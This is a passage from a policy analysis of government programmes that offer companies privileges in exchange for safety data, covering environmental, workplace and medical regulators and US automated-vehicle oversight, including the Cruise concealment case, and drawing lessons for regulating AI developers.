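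This is mostly a safe harbour, and a full waiver is more generous than the discount in Kaplow and Shavell's model. The exclusions preserve some deterrence, because a company can't count on a waiver for the worst harms or for breaking the same rule twice.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. They combined disclosures with inspection records from 1991 to 2003 and reports of toxic releases caused by abnormal events such as leaks and burst tanks. They asked whether facilities that disclosed a violation later had fewer of these releases, and whether regulators inspected those facilities less.

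On average, facilities improved and regulators inspected them less. But when Toffel and Short divided the facilities by their past records, they found strong evidence of both effects only among those with clean records. Facilities with worse records showed no clear improvement, and regulators did not significantly reduce their inspections. Regulators seem to have relaxed where it was safe. The abstract of the version published in 2011 reports that disclosers improved in both compliance and environmental performance, but does not mention a difference between those with good and bad past records.

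These results are more encouraging than those for Performance Track. Toffel and Short suggest this is because admitting to a violation is better evidence of good intentions than promising to improve. Joining most voluntary programmes demands little of a company, so a careless company can do it as easily as a careful one. Admitting to a violation is risky because it may draw the regulator's attention to other problems, so a company that expects to fail a closer inspection has more reason to stay quiet.

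The main weakness is that companies chose whether to disclose. A new plant manager who cares about the law might report an old violation and fix leaking tanks, but would have fixed the tanks without the policy. The measure of abnormal releases also depends on what facilities report, so a facility with better internal checks could notice and report more leaks, which would hide some of the improvement. The policy may also have helped some facilities with poor records, even though there is no evidence that it did.

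*Should you turn yourself in?* (Stafford, 2007), a study of hazardous waste enforcement, also found that facilities were less likely to be inspected after disclosing. In this study, however, facilities with good records benefited less than those with poor ones, perhaps because inspectors already seldom visited the good ones. If facilities with poor records also fail to improve after disclosing, as Toffel and Short's 2008 results suggest they might, inspectors would be relaxing scrutiny of facilities that still need it.

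EPA had never promised fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant, so a company thinking of reporting itself could not know which view its inspector would take. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a mistake in one area probably meant mistakes in others.

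Stafford also found that facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors visited them often, as one would expect if the fear of discovery makes a discount attractive. Other research on the policy found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased its use. It found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they used it more for breaches of reporting requirements than for serious emissions. Like the number of warnings in Ding's model, the number of disclosures would be a poor measure of success.

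### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has offered a similar arrangement since 1982. Its Voluntary Protection Programs exempt workplaces from routine inspections if they maintain a comprehensive safety system and low injury rates. EPA modelled Performance Track on this scheme. OSHA's scheme had 2,339 members by late 2013, including those in state-run programmes.

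The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how OSHA checked that members still deserved the exemption. Its report, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), focused on 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's programme files for these sites did not record how its staff had responded to the deaths. GAO then read the inspection files and interviewed regional officials. It found that some of the sites had committed safety violations related to the deaths, including one with seven serious violations. Sites that no longer met the standard had stayed in the programme.

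GAO also compared members' injury and illness rates with industry averages. At 12% of sites, at least one three-year average was worse than the industry's. The results at the other 88% do not show that membership improved safety, because OSHA required low injury rates for entry and most members would have beaten the average anyway. The deaths at 30 sites do not show that members were more dangerous than other workplaces either, because GAO did not compare members with a matched group outside the programme. GAO's evidence is about OSHA's oversight, and it shows serious failures there.

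OSHA had commissioned a study of the programme's effect on safety from the polling company Gallup, but GAO judged the results neither reliable nor valid. OSHA also gave its regional offices targets for new members, and membership doubled between 2003 and 2008. In the four regions that kept usable records, OSHA approved between 83% and 99% of applications. By 2013, it had asked only 22 sites to leave the programme, and another 979 had left by choice.

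An agency that measures its success by counting members has a reason not to expel them. GAO recommended that OSHA document its response to deaths and serious injuries, check that its regional offices followed the rules, and set performance goals for the programme. OSHA's acting head acknowledged weaknesses, and Barab (2009), in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, ordered regional offices to make changes.

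### Pilots in medicine and finance

The closest parallel to AI may be Pre-Cert, a pilot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran for medical software from 2017 to 2022. Like AI models, medical apps change too often for a slow review of every version. The FDA planned to assess the company as well as the product. A developer with good internal practices would get a faster review and supply data on how its software performed once patients were using it.

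Nine companies took part in the FDA's pilot, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. The FDA tested the new process alongside its ordinary reviews but never made the faster route permanent. In 2022 it concluded that the approach did not fit existing medical device law and would need new legislation. The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether companies will supply good performance data in exchange for faster review. It does show that an agency should check whether it has the legal power to grant a privilege before asking companies for data in return.

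The FDA had earlier made drug companies a more modest offer. It invited them to submit exploratory data on how patients' genes affect their response to drugs, and promised not to use those data in deciding whether to approve the drugs. This safe harbour let companies discuss new science with the agency's experts without putting a product at risk, and the FDA did not need to add faster review or an exemption. The same promise would be much harder to make about advanced AI, because an official who learned from exploratory tests that a model could help someone build a biological weapon could hardly agree to ignore the finding.

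Financial regulators have gone further in relaxing rules for the companies that take part. In Britain's regulatory sandbox, financial technology start-ups test products on real customers under the regulator's supervision. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues compared companies that entered the sandbox with companies that had not, and found that entry helped companies raise capital. They attribute this partly to investors knowing more about a company that the regulator has examined.

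This investment benefits the start-ups and suggests that entry is a privilege worth having, but it is not evidence that their products were safe. Investors may pay more for a company because it faces fewer rules or because they treat admission as an official endorsement, and neither protects customers from bad loans. A researcher would need to compare customers' losses and complaints to judge safety, and could look for rules that the regulator changed because of what it saw in the trials to judge whether it learned anything. Investment will be just as incomplete a measure for AI sandboxes, whose supporters could also cite it as a sign of success.

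### How volunteers distort the results

Suppose that careful factories reduce their pollution by 10% a year and other factories by 2%, whatever the government does. If the careful factories join a programme and the others don't, the programme will appear to reduce members' pollution by an extra 8 percentage points a year, although it has had no effect.

Timing can mislead in the same way. Suppose a factory averages two spills a year but has four in one bad year, and its embarrassed manager joins a voluntary programme. Spills will probably fall back towards two the next year, even if the manager does nothing else. An evaluator who only compared spills before and after joining would credit the programme with halving them.

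Researchers try to deal with both problems by comparing members with similar companies that stayed out, but this accounts only for differences they can observe. Coglianese and Nash could match sites by industry and size, but the difference that mattered was in managers' attitudes, which they discovered only by talking to the managers. They then surveyed a much larger group, and 678 sites replied. The table shows average ratings from sites that had applied to Performance Track and sites that never had. Higher numbers mean greater importance.

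| | Applied | Never applied |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible benefits of voluntary programmes** | | |
| Exemption from inspections | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| Faster permits | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Recognition as a top performer | 4.19 | 3.58 |
| **Possible costs** | | |
| Information becomes available to others | 2.61 | 3.12 |
| Government scrutinises the site more closely | 2.55 | 3.24 |

Applicants and non-applicants valued lighter regulation about equally, so it can't explain why only some companies applied. Applicants cared more about recognition and worried less about disclosure and scrutiny. This fits the theory that the companies that find disclosure least burdensome volunteer first. In the simplest version of the theory, these are also the safest companies, but there was no evidence of this in the matched pairs. Some managers who avoided the programme ran clean factories and disliked publicity.

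The survey has selection problems of its own, since only 33% of the applicants and 21% of the other sites that received it replied, and managers who answer questionnaires may be more outgoing than those who do not. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about inferring that an AI developer's models are safe because it volunteers for testing. It might just have a large policy team and like working with governments. A developer that refuses might have something to hide or might only be worried about leaks.

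If more companies applied than a programme could take, the agency could choose among them at random and compare those chosen with those turned away. This would be the cleanest way to measure the programme's effect, though only on companies that want to join. However, because there are only a few leading AI developers, chance differences between the two groups could easily be larger than that effect.

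### What outcome data leave out

Supporters of these programmes argue that pollution and injury statistics leave out much of the programmes' value, partly because members made progress where no law required it. For example, EPA credited Performance Track members with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water and reducing greenhouse gas emissions. But using less water and energy also saves money, so many sites outside the programme had the same reason to improve, and EPA never showed that members improved faster.

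The claim that these programmes build trust is harder to dismiss. In a 2004 survey, Performance Track members said their most important reason for joining and staying was a cooperative relationship with regulators. A company that trusts an agency may tell it about a problem early, a benefit that emissions data would not show. Some managers told Coglianese and Nash that they expected this goodwill to help if regulators discovered a minor breach of the rules. That expectation could encourage companies to be open, but the same goodwill could make inspectors reluctant to punish companies they know well, which is how regulatory capture can begin.

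The best defence of these programmes is that officials learn things they can use elsewhere. A RAND Corporation assessment, *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track Program* (Rudavsky, 2010), judged Performance Track a mixed success but still urged EPA to seek new approaches. Despite their criticism, Coglianese and Nash accept that companies eager to engage with regulators can show them how an industry works from the inside, and that this could improve later rules.

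The evaluations give one clear example of officials learning from the access that came with membership. Performance Track required every member to have a system for managing its environmental effects. Applications rarely revealed any problem with these systems, but when EPA officials visited 24 members in 2003, they found that 15 had systems below the required standard. The EPA began requiring certification by an outside body, and the problems declined. Officials visited fewer than a third of the sites they admitted.

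## What companies say about why they withhold safety data

Factory records can show which companies volunteered data, but not why the others refused. Researchers in three recent studies asked people in automated driving, in small firms that sell AI to local governments, and in organisations that build or test AI models why companies withhold data. They interviewed 41 people in total, ten of whom worked for public bodies. The researchers didn't make anyone a real offer in exchange for data, so the studies are better evidence of what worries companies than of what would change their minds.

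### Automated driving companies

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 people who work with records of crashes and near-crashes, each from a different organisation. Six worked for traditional carmakers or their suppliers, and six were specialists in automated driving, including a professor. The interviews were held by video in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Two of the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes they had not chosen in advance. The team then traced how each interviewee's company collected, sorted and reused its data.

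All the interviewees agreed that sharing safety data would be useful. One complained about the number of automated cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data. But companies share little beyond what crash-reporting rules require, and no interviewee reported using outsiders' safety-critical data to design vehicles.

The interviewees played down two obstacles that earlier research had emphasised. They said privacy was manageable because most of them already blurred faces, and they saw it as more of a pretext than a real barrier. They also thought companies could handle the volume of data by sharing summaries or smaller samples, as they already do internally.

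They worried much more about what competitors could learn from the records. A company has to decide which moments count as dangerous, and its choices show how it thinks about safety. For example, one team used people lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist, because riders usually end up there after such a crash. Anyone who received the team's collection of crashes could learn the same trick. Records can also reveal the design of sensors and unreleased prototypes, show where the software fails, and raise awkward questions about legal fault.

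An AI developer's failed safety tests are probably similarly valuable to a competitor. A collection of prompts that got past a model's safeguards shows what the developer looks for and what it missed.

Preparing the records is also expensive. One manager said there was no easy way to look up the 20 situations in which a vehicle struggled most. Another interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data, all in the United States. Companies also keep data they haven't found a use for yet, in case it turns out to be valuable. This would complicate an exchange, because a company can't easily decide what to accept in return for records whose value it doesn't know.

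Sandhaus and colleagues recommend incentive programmes that help cover the cost of collecting data, and expect these to motivate companies immediately. Their own findings give reason to doubt this, because paying for labelling work would not reassure a company that mainly fears losing its lead.

Some of their other proposals fit the findings better. Policymakers could separate knowledge essential for safety, which companies should share, from design insights, which companies could keep. Companies could help build a common simulator for testing vehicles, contributing what they know about dangerous situations without having to hand over records. Universities could act as intermediaries. Several interviewees said they would be more open to sharing with academics, because it would improve their company's reputation and expose less to competitors.

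### Vendors answering government buyers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies a form that already works rather like an exchange. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, asks AI vendors to complete a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions about how their product works and how well it performs. In practice, vendors must submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition lists completed factsheets in a public registry, where buyers can search for products.

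The researchers interviewed nine vendors and ten public officials for about 20 hours in total, and scored 39 completed factsheets. The vendors sold products for tasks such as evaluating proposals and analysing surveys. None had more than 200 employees, so their situation is very different from that of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 factsheets got the top score of 3 for this. However, 22 got the lowest score on training data. Performance results were missing from 21 factsheets, although 18 of these mentioned some way of measuring performance. No factsheet scored 3 for performance. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another answered the performance question with a marketing claim that its product reduced the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90%.

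The coalition mainly checks whether a factsheet is complete, not whether its answers are accurate or informative, so a vendor can get access to buyers by filling every box with generalities. Economic theory predicts this problem of less revealing data, and here vendors can get the privilege without deceiving the government because its test is so easy to pass.

The factsheets rarely helped officials judge or compare products. Some officials relied instead on general security and management certificates, which give little information about whether a model is accurate or biased. Better answers would not have helped every buyer, since both vendors and officials said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical details. One official cared only whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

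Factsheets were more useful for starting a conversation. One official recalled a vendor that gave honest but imperfect answers because it felt safe with the agency and knew the questions were not a trap. Officials could also follow up on vague answers. If a vendor wrote that it controlled bias through human review, for example, they could ask what the reviewers did.

Vendors gave two main reasons for leaving information out. The first was that competitors might obtain their answers through public-records laws. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Vendors were especially protective of their methods, such as how they wrote prompts or adapted a model. The second reason was that many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on.

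Kuehnert and colleagues also asked about rewards. In their interview guide, they suggested badges, preferred listing in a marketplace and faster contracting, and described a scheme in which better factsheets would earn higher badges and larger benefits. The answers would bear directly on whether exchanges work, but the paper doesn't report them. It does report that vendors wanted attention from buyers, and that one said this mattered especially to small companies. Preferred listing would therefore probably appeal to vendors, but it is much less clear that it would get them to reveal their test methods. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify quality based on factsheets alone.

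These accounts come from a fairly willing group, because the researchers volunteered in the coalition and first approached people who were active in its meetings. Vendors that avoid the coalition may have stronger objections, or may not sell to local governments.

### Developers of AI models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at what model developers publish about seven social effects, including bias, privacy and energy use. They scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources mostly by outsiders, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed one). In September and October 2025, they also interviewed ten people: five from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil society group.

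The interviews were about public reporting, so they are only an indirect guide to what a developer would tell a government privately about dangerous abilities. One company employee said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business metrics or were legally required. Another said that companies didn't report environmental effects because they didn't want to look bad. Other interviewees blamed a shortage of research staff and good methods.

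Published reports can be used to check some of these explanations. Developers' average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Part of the fall may reflect a different mix of developers, but Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting declined within individual companies. A company that used to publish energy figures cannot plausibly say that there is no way to measure them. A lack of methods is a more believable explanation for why only 8% of developers' reports have ever covered the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators.

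Developers also know that the information they withhold is useful. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, access to model internals or even basic documentation. Developers acknowledged that they relied on such information to be confident in their own safeguards.

Reuel and colleagues' interview guide listed some possible incentives for better reporting: good publicity, regulation, more staff, and customers who care about the results. It did not include computing time, permits or government contracts, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether a developer would open its models to get a data centre approved sooner.

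### How far to trust the answers

People may give the reason that sounds best. The driving interviewees effectively accused their own industry of this when they called privacy a pretext. But competitive advantage is a respectable reason too, and an employee may find it easier to mention than the fear that crash records would help someone sue. The interviewees were more open to sharing data with universities, which suggests that competition is a real concern, since universities don't compete with carmakers. Their openness is also consistent with a fear of regulators, because universities can't order recalls.

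Interviewees may not know the real reason their company withholds data. Most of those in the driving study were engineers and researchers, who could describe the work of labelling data from experience. But lawyers and executives may have the final say on releasing it, for reasons they don't explain to the engineers.

All three studies relied partly on personal or professional contacts. Sandhaus and colleagues had tried to recruit more openly, but found it difficult because companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. The most secretive companies are therefore probably missing, so the obstacles may be worse than the interviews suggest. None of the papers gives an overall response rate, though Reuel and colleagues say responses were much less common outside Europe and North America.

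An experiment would be more convincing than further interviews. A government could offer some companies payment for their data and others stronger confidentiality, then compare what each group shared. The experiment would work better with smaller vendors, like those in the GovAI Coalition, than with the few leading AI developers.

### Which obstacles a privilege could pay for

The table sorts the obstacles by what seems most likely to remove them. The studies did not test these remedies, so the last column is a judgement.

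| Obstacle | Who raised it | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, labelling and preparing data takes work | Driving companies | Privilege |
| Evaluations do not help the business | Model developers | Privilege |
| Competitors could learn design secrets | Driving companies, vendors | Legal or technical protection |
| Answers could become public | Vendors | Legal protection |
| Records could show who was at fault | Driving companies | Legal protection |
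| The company does not have the information | Vendors | Neither |
| Nobody has a good way to measure the effect | Model developers | Neither |

The first two obstacles are the easiest to overcome with incentives. If a contract depends on good test results, running the tests helps the business. But the largest AI developers already have plenty of money, and may instead be short of time from the few employees who understand a system well enough to explain it. Better organisation could save some of that time. Charnock and colleagues, writing about evaluators who work inside AI companies, suggest standard contracts and a designated employee to coordinate each assessment.

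Protecting a trade secret is usually cheaper than paying for its loss. A vendor worried that public-records laws will expose its answers to a competitor needs a legal exemption, and more computing time wouldn't prevent that exposure. For evaluators on site, Charnock and colleagues propose supervision, keeping them away from unrelated work, limits on what they can take out of the building, and cooling-off periods in their contracts. Charnock and colleagues based these proposals on their own analysis of what developers may fear, not on interviews with developers.

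Data can only be protected so far when the sensitive part is also the useful part. Some technical methods let companies learn from each other's data without exchanging it, and one driving interviewee's company was developing such a system. But a government that wants to know where a model's safeguards fail has to see the failures, or at least a reliable summary of them. It can promise to keep this information from competitors, but removing it would defeat the purpose of collecting the data.

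Offering a company privileges or protection doesn't help if the company doesn't have the information. If a vendor doesn't know how the model underlying its product was trained, the government has to ask the model's developer. If nobody knows how to measure an effect, the government has to pay for research first.

Bad results don't fit neatly into the table. Confidentiality can spare a developer public embarrassment, but the developer may also fear that officials will act on the results, for example by delaying a release. Officials can't realistically remove that fear with a promise to ignore the results, like the one the FDA made to drug companies.

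## The record of automated vehicle testing

US governments have offered makers of automated cars a title, a permit, an exemption from vehicle standards and free analysis in exchange for safety data. They have also ordered companies to report it. These attempts show how companies responded to real offers, which interviews can't show. Automated driving resembles advanced AI in that the company holds most of the evidence about how its system fails. But outsiders are much more likely to notice a crash on a public street than a failure inside an AI company.

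### Ten proving grounds

In November 2016, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) invited test tracks, race tracks, cities, highway corridors and campuses to apply for the title of "Automated Vehicle Proving Ground". Applicants had less than four weeks to submit a proposal of up to 15 pages. Each site had to commit to sharing its approach to safety and the safety data from its tests. It also had to appoint a safety officer, who would meet the other sites' officers every quarter. In return, the department offered the title and a place in a "Community of Practice", but no money.

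The notice was inconsistent about which data sites should share. The mandatory criteria covered safety data from testing and operation in general, but the description of the scheme mentioned only "non-proprietary/non-confidential safety data". Under the narrower wording, a site could withhold anything that it or its customers regarded as a trade secret.

On January 19, 2017, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) chose ten automated vehicle proving grounds from 64 applications. The winners included the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and a partnership in Texas. *Key Trends and Partnerships in USDOT AV Proving Grounds* (Eno Center for Transportation, 2017) notes that this was Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx's last full day in office.

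The U.S. Department of Transportation later described the outcome in a report to Congress, *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds*. None of the ten sites had signed the data-sharing agreement or any other agreement with the department. None had shared test data or even best practices, and the Community of Practice had never formed. The department had done nothing for the sites either. It said that the designations had not affected its decisions and that it no longer recognised them.

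The administration that ended the scheme also wrote this account, so it had a reason to describe the scheme as already defunct. Still, any of the ten sites could easily have contradicted a false claim that nobody had signed or shared anything. The larger problem is that the account leaves out whether officials ever pressed the sites to sign the agreement, so the sites may have refused or may never have heard from the department again.

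### Why the data never came

The title was probably worth very little. When Schmidt (2018), in *Corridor's autonomous car research 'very competitive'*, asked people at the Iowa site about losing it, the director of the site's driving simulator said the loss would have no impact. A local development official said the title had raised the area's profile and helped start conversations with some companies, but "there was never money tied to that".

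Yet 64 applicants wanted the designation enough to write a proposal. The department made the mistake of awarding it before anyone had signed the data-sharing agreement. After that, sites had nothing more to gain by sharing data, and the department never required them to share it to keep the designation. It later withdrew the designation from all ten sites at once, on the grounds that the government shouldn't favour particular locations.

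The department had also made its offer to the wrong party, because the cars and their recordings usually belong to the companies testing at a track, not to its owner. The Eno Center listed Uber and Delphi as testers in the Pittsburgh area, and Honda and the truck developer Otto as partners of a site in California. Because the federal title went to the sites, these companies had no reason of their own to give up data for it. Even the applications contained secrets. Penn State University's Larson Transportation Institute, one of the winners, stated on the cover of its *Application for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds* (2016) that the document included confidential business information.

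Two other explanations, the lack of a statute and the change of government, are weaker. No statute authorised the programme, which helps to explain why it had no budget and why the next administration could drop it easily. But companies can share data without a legal requirement, and carmakers soon did. The change of government surely hurt the programme, which was only one day old, but the new administration did not oppose collecting data. In 2018, it helped carmakers set up a partnership to pool safety data, and a department official told Schmidt that the department hoped to offer $60 million in grants for demonstrations of automated vehicles, with a focus on data sharing and safety.

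The evidence can't establish how much each of these problems contributed, because all ten sites had the same weak privilege, lacked the same statute and went through the same change of government.

In its report to Congress, the department argued that special benefits were unnecessary because private companies were already investing tens of billions of dollars in automated vehicles. That is a good argument against subsidising tests, but the scheme was also meant to produce shared data. Heavy private investment doesn't make companies share what they learn, and may well make them more secretive.

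### California's road permits

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test automated cars on the state's public roads, and it must report crashes and other data to keep the permit. Companies value this permit far more than a title. For a company that needs to be in California, the reporting requirement is close to a mandate. But no company has to test there, and the DMV can withdraw the permit, so the arrangement shows that a government can get data in exchange for a valuable privilege.

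For years, the best-known data from the programme were disengagement reports. Companies had to tell the DMV each year how often the automated system switched off because it detected a failure or the safety driver had to take over immediately to keep the car safe. Journalists and investors often used the results to rank companies.

Developers and researchers have long criticised the measure. A company that reports one disengagement in 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads may have a worse system than one that reports ten in 10,000 miles through central San Francisco. Companies also have to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company can improve its score by choosing easier roads or, more dangerously, by encouraging its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Disengagements by a safety driver also can't measure the safety of a car that has no driver.

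Crash reports have also contained little detail. Sandhaus and colleagues point out that companies described crashes to the DMV on text forms. Even the most comprehensive public datasets of automated vehicle crashes lack the exact time of the crash, the car's speed at impact and a detailed record of its movements. An engineer at another company would need those details to learn from the crash.

The DMV can require more detail than it publishes, but companies then worry about public-records requests, as the vendors in the GovAI Coalition do. In January 2022, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sued the DMV to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application in response to such a request. The application explained how Waymo handled emergencies and difficult driving conditions, and the company argued that these details were trade secrets. A state judge temporarily blocked the release the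 following month. Waymo had given the DMV the details to get a valuable permit, even though it was willing to go to court to keep competitors from seeing them.

### What happened when Cruise left something out

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an automated car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

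Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended the permits that let Cruise carry passengers and test without a driver. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV set no end date and said it would restore the permits only when Cruise had met the agency's requirements.

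Cruise disputed this account. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video multiple times at the meeting. The California Highway Patrol, whose officers were also there, backed the DMV. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interfered. This finding makes a deliberate attempt to hide the footage less likely. The firm also found that the employees hadn't told the regulators about the dragging, which the poor connection doesn't excuse.

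The DMV gave two separate reasons for suspending Cruise's permits: the company had concealed the dragging, and the car's behaviour showed that its vehicles were unsafe. The case is often treated as proof that a regulator can punish concealment by taking away a permit, but Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had described the dragging in full on the first day. It therefore had a strong financial reason to stay silent, like the hypothetical developer that discovers a serious problem just before a report is due.

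The threat also depended on another agency knowing the facts. If the crash had happened on a private test track, the DMV might never have learned that the car moved again.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its early reports to the federal road-safety regulator, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Losing its permits was far more serious, because it had to stop its commercial driverless service in California, its most important market. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, but it blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension wasn't the only cause.

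### California's new rules

The state has since changed the data it collects and the penalties it can impose. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted on April 28, 2026, some of which take effect in stages.

Companies now have to report crashes, system failures, hard braking, cases where a car gets stuck, and miles driven. These measures depend less on a safety driver's judgement than disengagements do, and the mileage makes it possible to calculate rates. A company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it can offer commercial service. For heavy vehicles, the requirement is 500,000 miles at each stage. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles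 and operations are safe enough. Requiring more evidence at each stage avoids the mistake the federal government made with its proving grounds.

The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or location, or the weather in which it operates. These smaller penalties are useful because officials may hesitate to shut down a whole service over one late or incomplete report, and companies know this. The DMV could also use them to penalize self-reported failures more lightly, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, for example by imposing a speed limit for a failure the company reports honestly and a suspension for one it hides. The DMV hasn't promised to do this, and it is too early to tell how it will use the new powers.

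At the same time, the state opened its roads to automated trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which it had banned. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) calls this a milestone for trucking companies. In CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an executive at the truck developer PlusAI welcomed the rules for "establishing a clear path to commercialization". This suggests that companies will tolerate more demands for data if those demands come with access to a large market, though one favourable quotation doesn't prove that the industry is content with the reporting duties.

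### A federal exchange that never began

The closest thing to a federal exchange of privileges for data was AV STEP, a voluntary programme that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, proposed on January 15, 2025. Older safety standards assume that a car has a human driver, so a company that builds a robotaxi without a brake pedal or mirrors needs an exemption to put it on the road. AV STEP was designed partly to address this problem. It would have created an exemption route for automated vehicles and required companies that used it to supply safety data.

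Under NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), an applicant would submit information about how it designed, developed and operated its vehicles, and an independent assessor would review its safety case. NHTSA would then set conditions for that company. A participating company would report regularly and after certain events, and NHTSA would publish much of what it received. Vehicles with a trained person ready to intervene would enter at Step 1, and those without one at Step 2, where the company would have to show that its system was more mature.

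NHTSA wanted the data because it couldn't yet write a safety standard for automated driving. It said the necessary data, methods and metrics did not exist. It also said that acceptance into the programme would not be an assurance of safety, which might have discouraged companies from advertising their acceptance as an official endorsement.

The programme's main weakness was that few companies needed what NHTSA was offering. A company can generally put an automated system in a car that meets the existing standards without NHTSA's permission. A carmaker whose vehicles have steering wheels and pedals would have had to pay for an assessment and file quarterly reports, and would have gained only a chance to show its commitment to safety.

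The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents most large carmakers, told NHTSA that most potential applicants would probably not meet the participation condition, because the burdens would outweigh the benefit. It suggested reducing the burdens through less frequent reports, protection for details such as the type and position of sensors, and permission for companies to certify their own safety cases. It also asked NHTSA to increase the benefit by exempting participants from state rules.

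Some of these requests were reasonable. As the Alliance read the proposal, a company might have had to report within five days every time one of its cars exceeded the speed limit, which could have overwhelmed NHTSA with trivial reports. The request for self-certification was less reasonable because it would have removed the independent check on the data. An industry group also has a strong incentive to exaggerate a rule's burden while officials are still drafting it.

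NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency expected "sparse participation". Commenters had disagreed about whether federal or state governments should be in charge and had questioned the use of independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory.

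By then, the government had also been making exemptions easier to get. NHTSA expanded one exemption programme in April 2025 and simplified the general exemption process two months later. On the day it withdrew AV STEP, it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls. These changes may be sensible, since a passenger could press a brake pedal by accident, for example. But a company that can get an exemption more easily, or no longer needs one, has little reason to accept independent assessment and public reports in exchange for one.

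The programme never opened, so nobody knows how many companies would have joined. NHTSA based its forecast partly on comments from the companies that would have had to supply the data. It could have tested the forecast with a small pilot for companies that build cars without manual controls.

### Ordering companies to report

While AV STEP was failing, NHTSA was already receiving thousands of crash reports under its Standing General Order, which makes reporting mandatory. The order, first issued in 2021, covers fully automated systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. It named 106 companies as of May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

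A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five days of the company learning of the crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, and companies must report many less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA expects to receive 9,574 reports and updates a year.

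Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can claim confidentiality for only three of the published fields: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees the withheld text, but leaving the written account out of the public data creates a significant gap, because readers may not be able to tell what the car did wrong without it.

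NHTSA says the reports have informed numerous investigations. They are much less useful for comparing companies because, as NHTSA warns, some companies learn of more of their crashes than others do. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data automatically from its cars and learns of 95, while the other relies on customers' complaints and learns of 30. The published figures would make the first carmaker look about three times as dangerous.

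Companies also don't have to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate crashes per mile from the order's data alone. In 2026 NHTSA declined to require mileage, saying the order exists to give early warning of defects. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. This is a large omission, because near misses are probably more common than crashes and could reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

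Carmakers object to the order much as they objected to AV STEP. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) says NHTSA underestimates the work involved because companies have to examine every crash they hear about to find the ones they must report. It wants the agency to drop Level 2 systems from the order. It also argues that crash figures without mileage are of limited use, but it does not ask for mileage reports.

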